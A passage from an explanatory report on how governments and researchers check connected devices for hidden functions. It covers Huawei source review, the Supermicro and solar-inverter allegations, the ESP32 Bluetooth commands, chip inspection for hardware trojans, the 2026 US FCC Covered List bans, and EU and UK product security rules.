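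Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Huawei shared its source code because it wanted to keep selling to a handful of large customers whose government could shut it out. A marketplace seller facing the same threat can change its name. The company whose brand is on the bear may not have the source code if a contract manufacturer supplied the finished electronics. British operators could limit the damage from bad equipment by restricting who could communicate with it, which few families could do. Inspecting the bear's firmware would also not cover the server or the cloud model.

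Publishing the source code would be cheaper, because outsiders could then do the checking. The volunteers behind Debian, a free operating system, can rebuild more than 90% of its packages to match the distributed files exactly. The chip maker Espressif offers a setting for such reproducible builds in its development software. A toy maker could use that setting, publish its code and record the fingerprint of every update in a public log. However, Espressif supplies its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth code mostly in compiled form, so outsiders still couldn't read part of the firmware.

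### Supermicro's servers

Even when a build fully matches the source code, the electronics remain unchecked. Staff in Banbury also dismantled circuit boards and photographed them to spot later changes, according to the BBC's *Should the UK be worried about Huawei?*. Comparing boards with these photographs can reveal an added component, the subject of a famous hardware allegation.

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a unit of the Chinese military had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, a California company. Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley wrote that the chips had reached nearly 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that 17 people had confirmed the tampering. Most of their sources were anonymous. The magazine published illustrations of the chip but no photograph of an affected board and no laboratory report.

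Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Supermicro then hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co., which tested a sample of boards, including types sold to companies named in the story, and found no malicious hardware. This result does not prove the story false, because Supermicro chose and paid the investigators, and a sample could miss tampering aimed at a few customers.

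In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that an attack using a hardware implant is feasible. He demonstrated a small device that altered the code reaching the management processor on a Supermicro board. This processor lets administrators control a server remotely, even when its main system is not running. His demonstration had no bearing on whether anybody had installed such an implant.

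Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021, citing interviews with more than 50 people. It reported that the Pentagon had found servers sending data about its networks to China in 2010, that Intel had traced an intrusion to a Supermicro firmware update in 2014, and that the FBI had warned companies about added chips. Supermicro again rejected the allegations. Only the FBI warnings clearly involved an extra component, since the other two episodes concerned altered software.

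More sources make it more likely that American officials did worry about Supermicro, but they don't make up for the lack of an altered board. A soldered chip stays on its board, so if thousands of altered boards had gone to nearly 30 companies, somebody would probably have produced one in the eight years since. The published record is therefore strong evidence against tampering on the scale first reported, but much weaker evidence against a small, targeted operation. Bloomberg has not retracted either article.

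### Radios in solar inverters

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the form the electricity grid uses. The experts take such equipment apart to look for security problems. Many inverters connect to the internet for maintenance, and electricity companies put firewalls in front of them to block unwanted traffic. A separate cellular radio would let someone bypass the firewall.

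Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, who named no manufacturers. It could not determine how many inverters the experts had examined or how many contained the radios, and no technical report has appeared. The US Department of Energy said such functions might not be malicious, but buyers need to know everything a product can do. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a distortion of the country's infrastructure achievements.

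The claim about undocumented radios is easier to believe than Bloomberg's because much less would have to be true. Manufacturers often use one circuit board in several models, and a radio that customers pay for in one model may be left on the board in another. Remote monitoring would be another innocent reason to fit one. "Undocumented" means that the radios were missing from the product documents, and nobody else can check this without the model names. If the report is accurate, the radios were a hidden capability, but calling them a backdoor would require evidence that someone had installed them for secret access.

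An ordinary connection to the supplier can also give remote access without a hidden radio, as it did with the iLife vacuum and with inverters in November 2024. Reuters reported that somebody in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere that month, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye.

### A backdoor that became a hidden feature

Many cheap connected products contain the ESP32, a chip from Espressif. On 6 March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced at a conference in Madrid that it had found a backdoor in the chip. The claim spread quickly because Espressif had sold more than a billion units.

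In a Bluetooth device, host software gives instructions to a controller, which runs the radio. Tarlogic's researchers had found 29 undocumented commands that let the host read and change the controller's memory, alter the address that identifies the device, and send low-level Bluetooth messages that it could not normally send.

The risk depended on who could issue the commands. On an ESP32, the host software usually runs on the same chip as the controller, so a person who can send the commands already controls the device. Espressif replied within days that these were debugging commands for its own testing, that nobody could trigger them over Bluetooth or the internet, and that it would provide a software update to remove access to them. It acknowledged, however, that in products where the ESP32 provides Bluetooth for a separate computer, someone who had broken into that computer could use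 the commands to reach the chip too.

Tarlogic then amended its announcement to say that "hidden feature" was more appropriate than "backdoor". The security firm Dark Mentor noted that chips from other manufacturers, including Texas Instruments and Broadcom, have similar private commands. The finding was still useful, because an intruder who had already taken over a device might use the commands to make an infection harder to remove, and Espressif's customers should have known about them. Anyone could buy the Espressif chip and repeat the test, and within a week the dispute had moved from whether the commands existed to what to call them. In the Supermicro and inverter cases, the existence of the alleged hardware has not been settled.

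### Comparing a chip with its drawing

A more ambitious attacker could change the chip itself. A hardware trojan is a malicious alteration to a chip's circuits, which someone might make at the factory after the designers have submitted their design. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and Ruhr University Bochum in Germany tested whether examiners could find one.

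The researchers had the original design files for four chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They opened each chip, ground it down to the layer that holds the transistors and photographed it with a scanning electron microscope. Software lined up the pictures with the design and compared them one standard cell at a time. Standard cells are the small ready-made blocks from which designers assemble a digital chip.

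Making altered chips would have been expensive, so a separate team altered the design files instead. The test compares a chip with its design file, so a mismatch looks the same whichever of the two was changed. The examiners found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three they missed were in the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000, and a person would have to check each one.

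The ESP32 is a 40-nanometre chip, so its features should be large enough to inspect this way. The examiners would need Espressif's design file, which the company has no obligation to share. Even with the file, they could find only differences between the design and the chip. Espressif deliberately built in its private Bluetooth commands, so a chip containing them would match the file. This kind of inspection protects a chip designer from a dishonest factory, but it does much less for a buyer who distrusts the designer.

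Some changes are harder to see than those in the German test. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues designed trojans that altered a few transistors only in their doping, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. The shapes on the chip stayed the same. A year later, a Japanese-led team showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes with extra work.

The microscope method also destroys the chip, so its results apply to other units only if they came from the same production run. In 2023 the hardware designer Andrew Huang, known as bunnie, described a method that leaves the chip intact. Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph some chips through the back while they are still on the circuit board. The pictures are too coarse to show individual transistors, but they can show whether a chip has a large block of circuitry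 that should not be there. An examiner without the design could use them to check whether the chips in two bears bought in different shops look alike, but both might contain the same unwanted circuit.

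## The US ban on new foreign-made routers, drones and robots

Since December 2025 a US rule has kept new models of several kinds of product off the market because of where companies make them, regardless of what a test of the device might show. This takes much less expert time than opening chips, reading source code and recording traffic for every product. The rule works through the Covered List, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates radio and telecommunications, has published since 2021.

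### From named companies to whole categories

Nearly every electronic product gives off some radio energy, so a company needs FCC authorisation to import or sell a new model in the United States. This system exists to stop devices from interfering with one another. A 2019 law also requires the FCC to list equipment that national security agencies judge to pose an unacceptable risk. At first, a listing mainly stopped phone companies from spending federal subsidies on the equipment. Since early 2023, the FCC has also refused to authorise new models of listed equipment. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the commission cannot change the list on its own and must carry out the agencies' determinations.

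The first entries, in March 2021, covered five Chinese companies: Huawei and ZTE (telecommunications equipment), Hikvision and Dahua (surveillance cameras), and Hytera (two-way radios). In 2022 the FCC added the security products of Kaspersky, the Russian company whose researchers examined a child's robot.

The FCC's move to restricting whole categories of equipment began with drones. A defence law required it to add the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel to its Covered List by 23 December 2025 unless a security agency cleared them (Mondaq, *In Unexpected, First-of-its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*). On 22 December the FCC listed their equipment and all foreign-made drones. It added three more categories within eight months. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change as an expansion beyond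 specific high-risk suppliers.

| Category | Date listed | What counts as foreign | Who can exempt a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and their main components | 22 December 2025 | Production abroad, with a temporary exception for products with enough American content | Department of War or Homeland Security |
| Home routers | 23 March 2026 | Any major stage of production abroad, including design | Department of War or Homeland Security |
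| Connected power inverters | 28 July 2026 | Anything that fails the federal "domestic end product" standard | Department of War or Homeland Security |
| Mobile robots | 28 July 2026 | Anything that fails the same standard | Department of War only |

The government narrowed some of these entries in 2026. In January it exempted drones on a list vetted for the military. It later removed toy drones, and in August it tightened the definition of an inverter, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

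This speed is part of the list's appeal. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) notes that the administration now seems to use the list instead of the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules. In *Tip of the Spear*, a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) call the mechanism "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind".

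### What "foreign-produced" means

The router entry has the broadest test of what counts as foreign-made. The FCC's notice (2026) treats manufacturing, assembly, design and development as stages of production, and it applies regardless of the producer's nationality. An American company that designed its routers in Taiwan and assembled them in Texas would probably need an exemption.

A robot or inverter counts as foreign unless it meets the standard for a "domestic end product" in federal purchasing rules. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, the maker must manufacture the product in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65 percent of the total component cost, rising to 75 percent in 2029. A robot vacuum with 200 dollars' worth of parts would need more than 130 dollars' worth of American parts.

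The standard may be looser for household goods. Morrison Foerster mentions an alternative for commercially available off-the-shelf products. In federal purchasing, these must still be made in an American factory but do not have to meet the cost test. If the FCC applies the standard the same way, a vacuum assembled in Ohio from mostly Chinese parts could qualify.

### The reasons the agencies gave

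The agencies based their determinations on both security and industrial concerns. The FCC (2025) said that the agencies feared foreign drones could be used for attacks, surveillance and data exfiltration. They also objected that relying on foreign drones weakens American drone makers. The router determination opens with a passage from the president's national security strategy about not depending on other countries for essential goods. Testing cannot resolve this concern about dependence, because even a perfectly secure router can come from a foreign factory.

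The security evidence on routers consists of attacks that exploited vulnerabilities. The agencies cited the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon hacking campaigns, which the US government links to China, and an October 2024 report in which Microsoft traced password-guessing attacks to compromised routers made outside the United States. None of these examples involved a backdoor planted by a manufacturer. The FCC's announcement quotes the agencies as warning against giving foreign actors "a built-in backdoor", but the attached determination uses the weaker phrase "potential built-in backdoors".

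The agencies warned that a foreign firm could turn inverters off or use their remote connections to collect data. The passages the FCC quoted concern ordinary connections and do not use the Reuters report about undocumented radios.

For robots, they warned that someone could use the data to spy on Americans or take control of the machines. The determination cites an incident in which a remote actor reached as many as 7,000 foreign robots in American homes, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). This appears to be the DJI Romo case. If so, the robots were vacuums in 24 countries, and the remote actor was an owner who reported the flaw.

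### A vacuum is covered, a talking bear is not

*FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, sets out the definition of an "advanced robotic device". The machine must

- be able to move on the ground,
- operate at a distance from a human, on command or in response to its sensors,
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms), including any docking station, and
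- contain a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation.

The software can run on the device or on a server, and the definition expressly includes the weights of AI models.

A robot vacuum meets all of these conditions, usually with the weight of its dock included. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* reports that new foreign models can no longer enter the country. The Unitree G1 humanoid also easily meets the conditions. DJI's Romo may have been covered since December, because the entry on DJI extends to its video surveillance equipment and the Romo has a camera.

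The 40-dollar talking bear has a microphone, a Wi-Fi connection and a cloud model, but it cannot move, so the ban would not apply to it at any weight. A wheeled robot such as Miko 3 can move, but it is covered only if it weighs more than 4.4 pounds, including any dock. Small tabletop robots generally weigh less.

Weight and mobility are reasonable criteria if the fear is that someone will seize control of a machine and cause physical harm, but they have little to do with eavesdropping. A two-pound robot in a child's bedroom can record as much speech as a thirty-pound one. The ban also doesn't list television boxes, although researchers have found far better evidence of malware installed before sale in those boxes than in any foreign router.

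The ban also applies only to new models. Shops can keep importing and selling the vacuums that the FCC authorised before July 2026, and owners can keep using theirs. The FCC has been stricter with the companies it names, and in June 2026 it also barred imports of their older, already authorised equipment. *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) describes this as closing a loophole. It was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tighter restrictions. The June measure did not cover older foreign drones and routers.

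### Chips from a listed company

Until recently, although a company on the list could not sell its own camera, another company could sell an identical one built around the listed company's chip. The FCC objected that some parts can compromise the whole device. In October 2025 it extended the ban to products containing radio transmitter modules from named companies, and in July 2026 the commissioners voted unanimously to include "logic-bearing" hardware, which broadly means parts that process data or run code. The rule took effect on 13 October 2026.

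Nine days later the FCC used it for the first time, refusing entry to a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). The FCC said HiSilicon markets its products as "designed for the surveillance market", with built-in face detection. Chairman Brendan Carr called the devices potential spyware.

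Many cameras can detect faces, and a function that the chip maker advertises is hardly secret. Smalley's account mentions no test in which either device sent data anywhere. The refusals therefore show whose chips the devices contained, which an examiner can often read from the markings on the chip, but not whether the devices did anything wrong.

The components rule applies only to companies on the list and their subsidiaries and affiliates, and only where the FCC would have refused the finished product had the listed company made it. Neither Espressif, whose chips run many cheap toys, nor AllWinner, whose chip ran the infected T95 television box, was on the list in August 2026. *Covered List Roundup*, also from Wiley, warns manufacturers that there is no central list of all the companies whose parts would trigger a refusal. According to Pillsbury, the FCC is considering whether to require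 detailed bills of materials. These would help, but they would still be the maker's own statements.

The same order requires online marketplaces to show a product's FCC identification number where they sell it, including products from outside sellers. That could help a marketplace recognise a toy that returns under a new seller's name, as the British campaigners' rabbit did. But a cheap toy built around a ready-made Wi-Fi module may carry only the module maker's number, which many unrelated products can share.

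### Conditional approval

A maker of foreign routers, drones, inverters or robots can ask for an exemption, which the government calls a conditional approval. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Routers to the Covered List* stresses that the FCC has no say in the outcome. The Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) or the Department of Homeland Security decides. Only the Department of War can approve exemptions for robots.

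Under the guidance, router makers applying for approval must disclose any foreign government influence, the nationality of their directors, and their ownership, including anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. They must list every component with its country of origin, say where the firmware comes from, and name the company responsible for software updates. They must also submit a dated plan, with planned spending, for moving manufacture to the United States, and report their progress every quarter. A company officer certifies that the information is accurate. Approvals for routers last up to 18 months.

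Some of this information would help anyone checking a device. A buyer of the talking bear cannot find out who writes its firmware or controls its updates, but an applicant has to disclose both. The guidance does not call for a sample of the device, its source code, security test results or a list of the servers it contacts. Its only question about testing is where it takes place. The departments can request more information, and drone approvals now depend partly on "updated vetting" that the FCC does not describe, so officials may do some technical checking out of public view.

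The scope of the approvals suggests that such checks cannot be the main basis for them. A table published by the FCC (2026) on 21 August lists 19 companies with approved routers, including Netgear, Amazon's eero, Nokia and SpaceX. Many approvals cover whole product lines. Tom's Hardware's *Netgear secures conditional approval from the FCC following router ban* quotes Netgear telling investors that it can launch new consumer routers while its approval lasts. The approval would therefore cover routers that Netgear has not yet designed, which nobody can have tested.

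Netgear's approval also raised questions about the manufacturing plan. The company makes its routers in several Asian countries, and its investor filings mentioned no move to American production. TechSpot's *Netgear becomes first router brand exempt from FCC foreign-made ban* found that neither the FCC nor Netgear had explained what the company had submitted. Netgear may have promised something it did not have to disclose.

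Netgear tells its customers that the FCC has designated their routers as "trusted and safe to use". The FCC made no such judgement, and the Department of War decided only that the routers did not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Huawei and Xiaomi similarly overstated the findings of British and German authorities.

### Updates for devices already in homes

Listing a whole category of devices would have stopped makers from fixing vulnerabilities in vacuums and routers that Americans already owned. FCC rules require authorisation for changes to an authorised product, even if only the software changes, and listed equipment cannot receive authorisation.

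The FCC therefore issued a waiver alongside the ban on each category. For robots and inverters, makers can send software and firmware updates to previously authorised models until at least 1 January 2029. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* explains that the waiver covers updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", such as those that patch vulnerabilities or keep a device working with new operating systems. The waiver for routers originally ran to 1 March 2027. In July the FCC proposed permanent rules that would let installed equipment keep receiving updates.

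The waiver lets makers fix flaws like the ones in Ecovacs vacuums, which would otherwise have stayed open. But it also leaves the foreign company with the power that most worried the agencies, because the vacuum will accept any update the maker signs. The waiver's published terms do not provide for anyone to inspect an update before it goes out. A maker that sent a harmful update would breach the terms, but someone would first have to discover it.

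Changes to hardware need a separate waiver, so a company that wanted to replace an insecure chip in an older vacuum would have to apply for one. The FCC has often granted these waivers for routers, but it granted the first for a robot only in October 2026. Until the FCC settles permanent rules, older designs will tend to stay on sale, with whatever weaknesses their hardware has.

Independent researchers may also find new foreign robots harder to obtain. The FCC currently lets organisations import up to 4,000 unauthorised devices for certain purposes, including development. It has proposed cutting the limit for listed equipment to 40, which would still be plenty for a laboratory that wanted to take a device apart.

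### The laboratories and a missing label

The authorisation system relies on private laboratories, many of them in China, to test products. In May 2025 the FCC (2025) adopted an order refusing recognition to laboratories and certification bodies that a foreign adversary or a company on the Covered List owns or controls. A 10 percent stake is enough to disqualify one. The FCC adopted a second order on laboratories in April 2026, and most of it took effect in June.

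These rules make it harder for a compromised laboratory to approve a product it should have rejected. The tests mainly measure radio emissions. They might reveal an undeclared transmitter if it was operating at the time, but they do not examine where a toy sends a child's voice or what its firmware can do, so a toy that leaks conversations can pass at an honest laboratory.

In March 2024 the FCC did create a scheme that would test security, a voluntary label for wireless consumer products called the Cyber Trust Mark. A recognised laboratory would test a product against criteria from NIST, the US standards agency, on matters such as access control, data protection and software updates. A code beside the label would link to more information, including how long the maker would supply security updates. The bear would be eligible unless a company on the Covered List had made it.

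The label does not seem to have reached the shops. The FCC chose UL Solutions, an American testing company, to run the scheme, then investigated its links with China in 2025, and the company withdrew that December. An executive order from June 2025 still calls for consumer connected products sold to the federal government to carry the label from 4 January 2027, which leaves very little time.

In the router determination, the agencies took their definition of a router from a NIST document that recommends security requirements for home routers, and quoted its warning about compromised routers. The guidance on conditional approvals does not call for applicants to show that their routers meet those requirements.

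### Whether origin is a good test

The best argument for judging a device by its origin is that its software can change after it has been tested. A laboratory can clear a vacuum in March, and its maker can replace the firmware in April. No government could examine every version of every cheap router and vacuum as closely as the British centre examined Huawei's equipment. A company's location changes less often than its software, and that location determines which government can compel the company to act. On this view, a government can ban a product without showing that it is harmful today.

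However, the FCC's current definition of origin is a poor guide to who controls updates. Fenwick points out that the ban covers robots that an American company designs at home but builds in Canada, Britain, Japan or South Korea. A robot designed by a foreign company but built in the United States with enough American parts may escape the ban, even though the foreign company could still hold the private key that signs the firmware and run the servers that receive the video. The router definition addresses this concern better because it includes design and development. The FCC has proposed applying the domestic-content standard to all the relevant categories, which would make the rule for routers less effective at addressing it.

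The ban also imposes costs on friendly countries. CCIA's *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC's 2026 Covered List Regime* (2026) estimates that requiring domestic production will cost American firms about $4.4 billion over five years, and that the whole regime will cost up to $7.7 billion. If firms passed on all of the $4.4 billion, each American household would pay roughly $7 a year. CCIA also calculates that barring production only in adversary countries would save $4.3 billion while keeping every ban on a named company.

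The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents technology companies, including Amazon and Google, which sell home routers and would benefit from looser rules, so its estimate should be treated with some caution. But CCIA says no agency has published an estimate of its own. The narrower ban would also keep much of the security argument, since a hostile government's power over a supplier is less of a concern when the factory and the company are in Japan. It would miss a Chinese-controlled company that moved its factory to Vietnam, unless the US government also looked at ownership.

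The president of the Technology Policy Institute, another Washington think tank, argued in a personal capacity that the FCC's treatment of Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022 was more targeted than the router ban and better able to survive a legal challenge (Technology Policy Institute, 2026). Carr disagrees with such criticism, and said on 30 September that the process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the July additions discriminatory and threatened countermeasures (Xinhua, *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products*, 2026).

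A ban based on origin also does nothing about insecure products from trusted companies. The US Justice Department said in January 2024 that most of the routers in a network used by the Volt Typhoon hackers were models from Cisco and Netgear, which are both American companies. The routers were vulnerable because they no longer received security updates. Building them in the United States would not have protected their owners, but requiring the companies to keep supplying updates might have.

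## Security rules for connected products in Europe and Britain

Britain and the European Union set security requirements that every connected product must meet, wherever its maker is based. These rules still allow governments to judge products by origin, as the United States does. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) stops member states from adding their own cybersecurity requirements for products on general sale, but lets them restrict suppliers on non-technical grounds.

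The main check is a conformity assessment, which ends in a formal declaration that a product meets the legal requirements. The maker can often carry it out alone. In the EU, some products must instead go to a notified body, an outside laboratory or certifier that a member state has authorised.

| Rules | Start date | What the maker must show | When an outside body must examine the product |
|---|---|---|---|
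| British product security regime | 29 April 2024 | Safe passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, a stated period of security updates | Never |
| EU radio equipment requirements | 1 August 2025 | Protection of networks, personal data and payments | If the maker has not fully followed recognised standards |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most duties | A secure design, and repair of flaws for years after the sale | For cameras and talking toys, if the maker has not fully followed recognised standards |
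| EU toy safety regulation | 1 August 2030 | Toy safety, recorded in a digital passport | If the maker has not fully followed recognised standards |

### Britain's three requirements

Britain's rules are the narrowest. A device may not come with a password that an outsider could guess. Its maker must publish a contact for reporting security problems and say how long it will supply security updates. A statement of compliance must accompany each product, but QIMA's *Managing and Maintaining UK PSTI Statements of Compliance* notes that the law requires no outside test or audit of it. Importers and distributors must check that the statement is included.

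The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the national product regulator, can stop sales, order recalls and fine a company up to £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But none of the three requirements concerns where a device sends data, so a television box with a backdoor could meet all of them.

### Radio equipment and a disputed password clause

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive covers almost anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Iceland cited it in 2019 when calling for the recall of a children's smartwatch, but its detailed cybersecurity requirements have applied only since August 2025. Internet-connected devices must not harm networks and must protect any personal data or payments they handle. Toys and wearable devices that can process personal data must protect it even if they never connect to the internet themselves, so the rules would cover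 a Bluetooth doll like Cayla.

The EN 18031 series of technical standards turns these requirements into tests. A maker that follows the standards can assess its own product and is presumed to comply. *The European Commission has incorporated EN 18031 into the harmonized standard*, by the Chinese government research institute CAICT, explains to exporters that a product needs a certificate from a notified body if it does not fully comply with the standards.

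The Commission accepted the standards only with restrictions. Productip's *EN 18031* (2025) cites, for example, two clauses that let a user choose not to set a password, which conflicts with the directive. A maker that relies on those clauses loses the right to assess its own product's compliance.

### A camera from Shenzhen

The Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers nearly all connected hardware and software. Suppose a company in Shenzhen makes a 30-euro indoor camera with an on-device model that recognises people, and a Dublin firm starts importing it in January 2028.

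The maker must first write a risk assessment covering how people will use the camera, what could go wrong and how the design deals with it. If the maker thinks a requirement does not apply, it must explain why. The camera must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. It must protect data, for example by encrypting it, and collect only what its intended purpose requires, so a camera that secretly sent pictures to an advertising company would break the law.

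The maker must also draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in the camera's software. The list must cover at least the "top-level dependencies", the components that the camera's own software uses directly, but it can leave out the components inside those. When somebody discovers a flaw in a common library, the maker can use the list to look up which products contain it. Huawei would have had trouble doing so with 70 copies of OpenSSL in one base station. The maker does not have to publish the list, but an authority can demand it.

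The Act also covers processing on remote servers if the product needs it to work and the maker designed it or had it designed. The server that let Sammy Azdoufal see into other people's homes would probably qualify, because owners control their DJI vacuums through it. A general cloud model that a toy maker rents from another company probably would not.

Security cameras and talking toys are on the Act's list of "important" products. The Shenzhen company can still assess its own camera if it fully follows EU standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which can either examine the design and a specimen or approve the company's whole quality system. Robot vacuums and television boxes are not on the list, so their makers will generally be able to assess their own products, despite the poor records of both.

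The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the camera. A notified body's number appears beside the mark only if the body approved the maker's quality system. If the body examined a specimen instead, the mark looks the same as on a camera that nobody outside the company has examined, and a buyer would have to find the declaration to tell the two apart.

### Five years of repairs

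The maker must normally fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, so a camera sold in January 2028 would need support until at least January 2033. The period can be shorter only if people are likely to use the product for less time. Before paying, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Security updates must be free and, where appropriate, install automatically unless the owner opts out.

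The maker must send security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible. This would let an owner accept a fix without accepting new functions, which most cheap devices do not allow today. An update that affects the camera's compliance or changes its intended purpose counts as a "substantial modification", and the assessment duties then apply again. But the maker initially decides whether an update qualifies, and no authority sees the update before it goes out.

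The Act's reporting rules already apply, including to products sold before they took effect. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns someone is maliciously exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The timetable for severe security incidents is similar. Makers send the reports through a single online platform to ENISA and national incident response teams, and must also tell affected users.

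Whether the 24-hour rule for exploited vulnerabilities applies depends largely on what the maker concludes. If intruders took over Ecovacs vacuums today, as they did in May 2024, the company would have a day to decide whether they had exploited a flaw in the product or only used stolen passwords, which was its explanation at the time. The rule does not apply when a researcher finds a flaw that nobody malicious has used.

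### When the maker is out of reach

The authorities can hold the Dublin importer responsible. Before selling the camera, it must make sure that the maker has done the assessment and written the technical file. It must put its own name and contact details on the product, its packaging or its papers, and keep the declaration for at least ten years. If it suspects that the camera is insecure, it must not sell it. A shop further down the supply chain mainly has to check the mark and the documents.

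An importer that sells the camera under its own brand takes on all the maker's duties. Many cheap devices run software from a contract manufacturer, so to meet those duties the importer will have to get the component list and a promise of future updates from that manufacturer. Many contracts probably include neither today.

A market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale, can demand the technical file and can ask for internal design and production documents where it needs them to judge compliance. The Act's confidentiality rules mention source code, so inspectors may sometimes see that as well. The authority can order repairs, withdrawal or a recall, and can act against a product that meets every requirement but presents a significant risk. In Germany, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2847*, a government bill,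 would add market surveillance to the law governing the BSI, the office that examined Xiaomi's phones.

If a parent orders the camera directly from a seller in Shenzhen, there may be no importer, because the Act defines one as a business established in the EU. General EU product safety law partly closes this gap. Listings on online marketplaces must name a responsible person in the EU, and the marketplaces must register with the EU's alert system and give authorities a point of contact. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) describes a check of nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces. The check found that 91 percent of the marketplaces had registered and named a contact, up from 53 percent a year earlier, but 42 percent of the listings lacked required details. Without those details, an inspector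 who finds a faulty product may have no one in Europe to contact.

Britain is further behind on regulating online marketplaces. OPSS reports that the government is consulting on reforms that would use powers from a 2025 law to hold marketplaces to the same safety standards as physical shops.

### A passport for toys

The EU's new toy safety regulation replaces the declaration of conformity with a digital product passport. A code on the toy, such as a QR code, links to the passport, so a parent, customs officer or marketplace can check it without writing to the maker. According to Bureau Veritas, a testing company, the passport must stay available for ten years, even if the maker goes bankrupt, and a separate service provider must hold a back-up copy.

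This would help with cheap toys whose sellers disappear. Like the FCC number in the United States, it might also help marketplaces spot a relisted toy, unless the maker created a new passport. But a maker that completes the passport is still making its own declaration that the toy complies. A customs officer who scans the code would learn whether that declaration exists, which may be enough to stop a toy without one, but not where the toy sends a child's voice.

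### What inspectors have found

There is little direct evidence on compliance with the security rules. The best British figures come from *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the government's technology department, DSIT. It identified 394 makers but got answers from only 33, partly because some feared admitting that they did not comply. Of those that answered, 17 had met the password requirement for all their products, 19 had published a contact for reporting security flaws and only nine had stated how long they would provide updates. The companies that answered were probably better prepared than the rest.

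The researchers also searched public information on 70 companies. They found a reporting contact for 24 of them, and could not tell whether update information existed for 34. The study took place just before the rules began, so companies have probably published more since. The researchers also found that 88 percent of brands sold products through online marketplaces, where OPSS has the most trouble finding a responsible company.

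OPSS lists its published enforcement actions from April 2025 to March 2026 under construction products and product safety, with no heading for the security of connected devices. Its inspectors may have settled cases informally, but a manufacturer reading the lists would have little reason to fear a fine for a weak password.

Other product checks suggest how common non-compliance might be. In OPSS's *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme*, 464 of the 583 products tested in 2024 and 2025, or 80 percent, broke at least one safety rule or standard. Inspectors tend to choose products they already suspect, so the rate across all products is probably much lower. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) found significant deficiencies affecting 7.7 million items of electronic equipment in 2025, including missing CE marks and missing details of the company responsible.

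Much of this work at the German agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, is reading labels. Its figures show that it checked 1,049 products for electromagnetic interference but took measurements on only 224, of which it judged 83 to carry a risk. Measuring interference is routine laboratory work, whereas finding out what a camera's firmware does can take an expert weeks. Authorities will therefore probably check the documents of many connected products but examine the software of very few.

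### A dishonest maker signs the same form

All four sets of rules are good at catching carelessness. A camera with a shared password or no encryption will fail a standard test, and a seller unaware of the rules will have no compliance file to show. But a maker that deliberately hides a function can still complete the required paperwork.

The Cyber Resilience Act prohibits much of what a dishonest maker might do, including collecting unnecessary data. But the evidence of compliance is a file that the maker writes, and a dishonest one would leave the hidden function out. An encrypted upload to a well-protected server could pass a test designed to find weak security. Examining a sample device may not help either, since Videostrong's television boxes passed Google's tests by loading their malicious code later. Even an authority that obtained the source code would struggle to confirm that it matched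 the shipped software, as British examiners did with Huawei, because the Act does not require makers to show that the two match.

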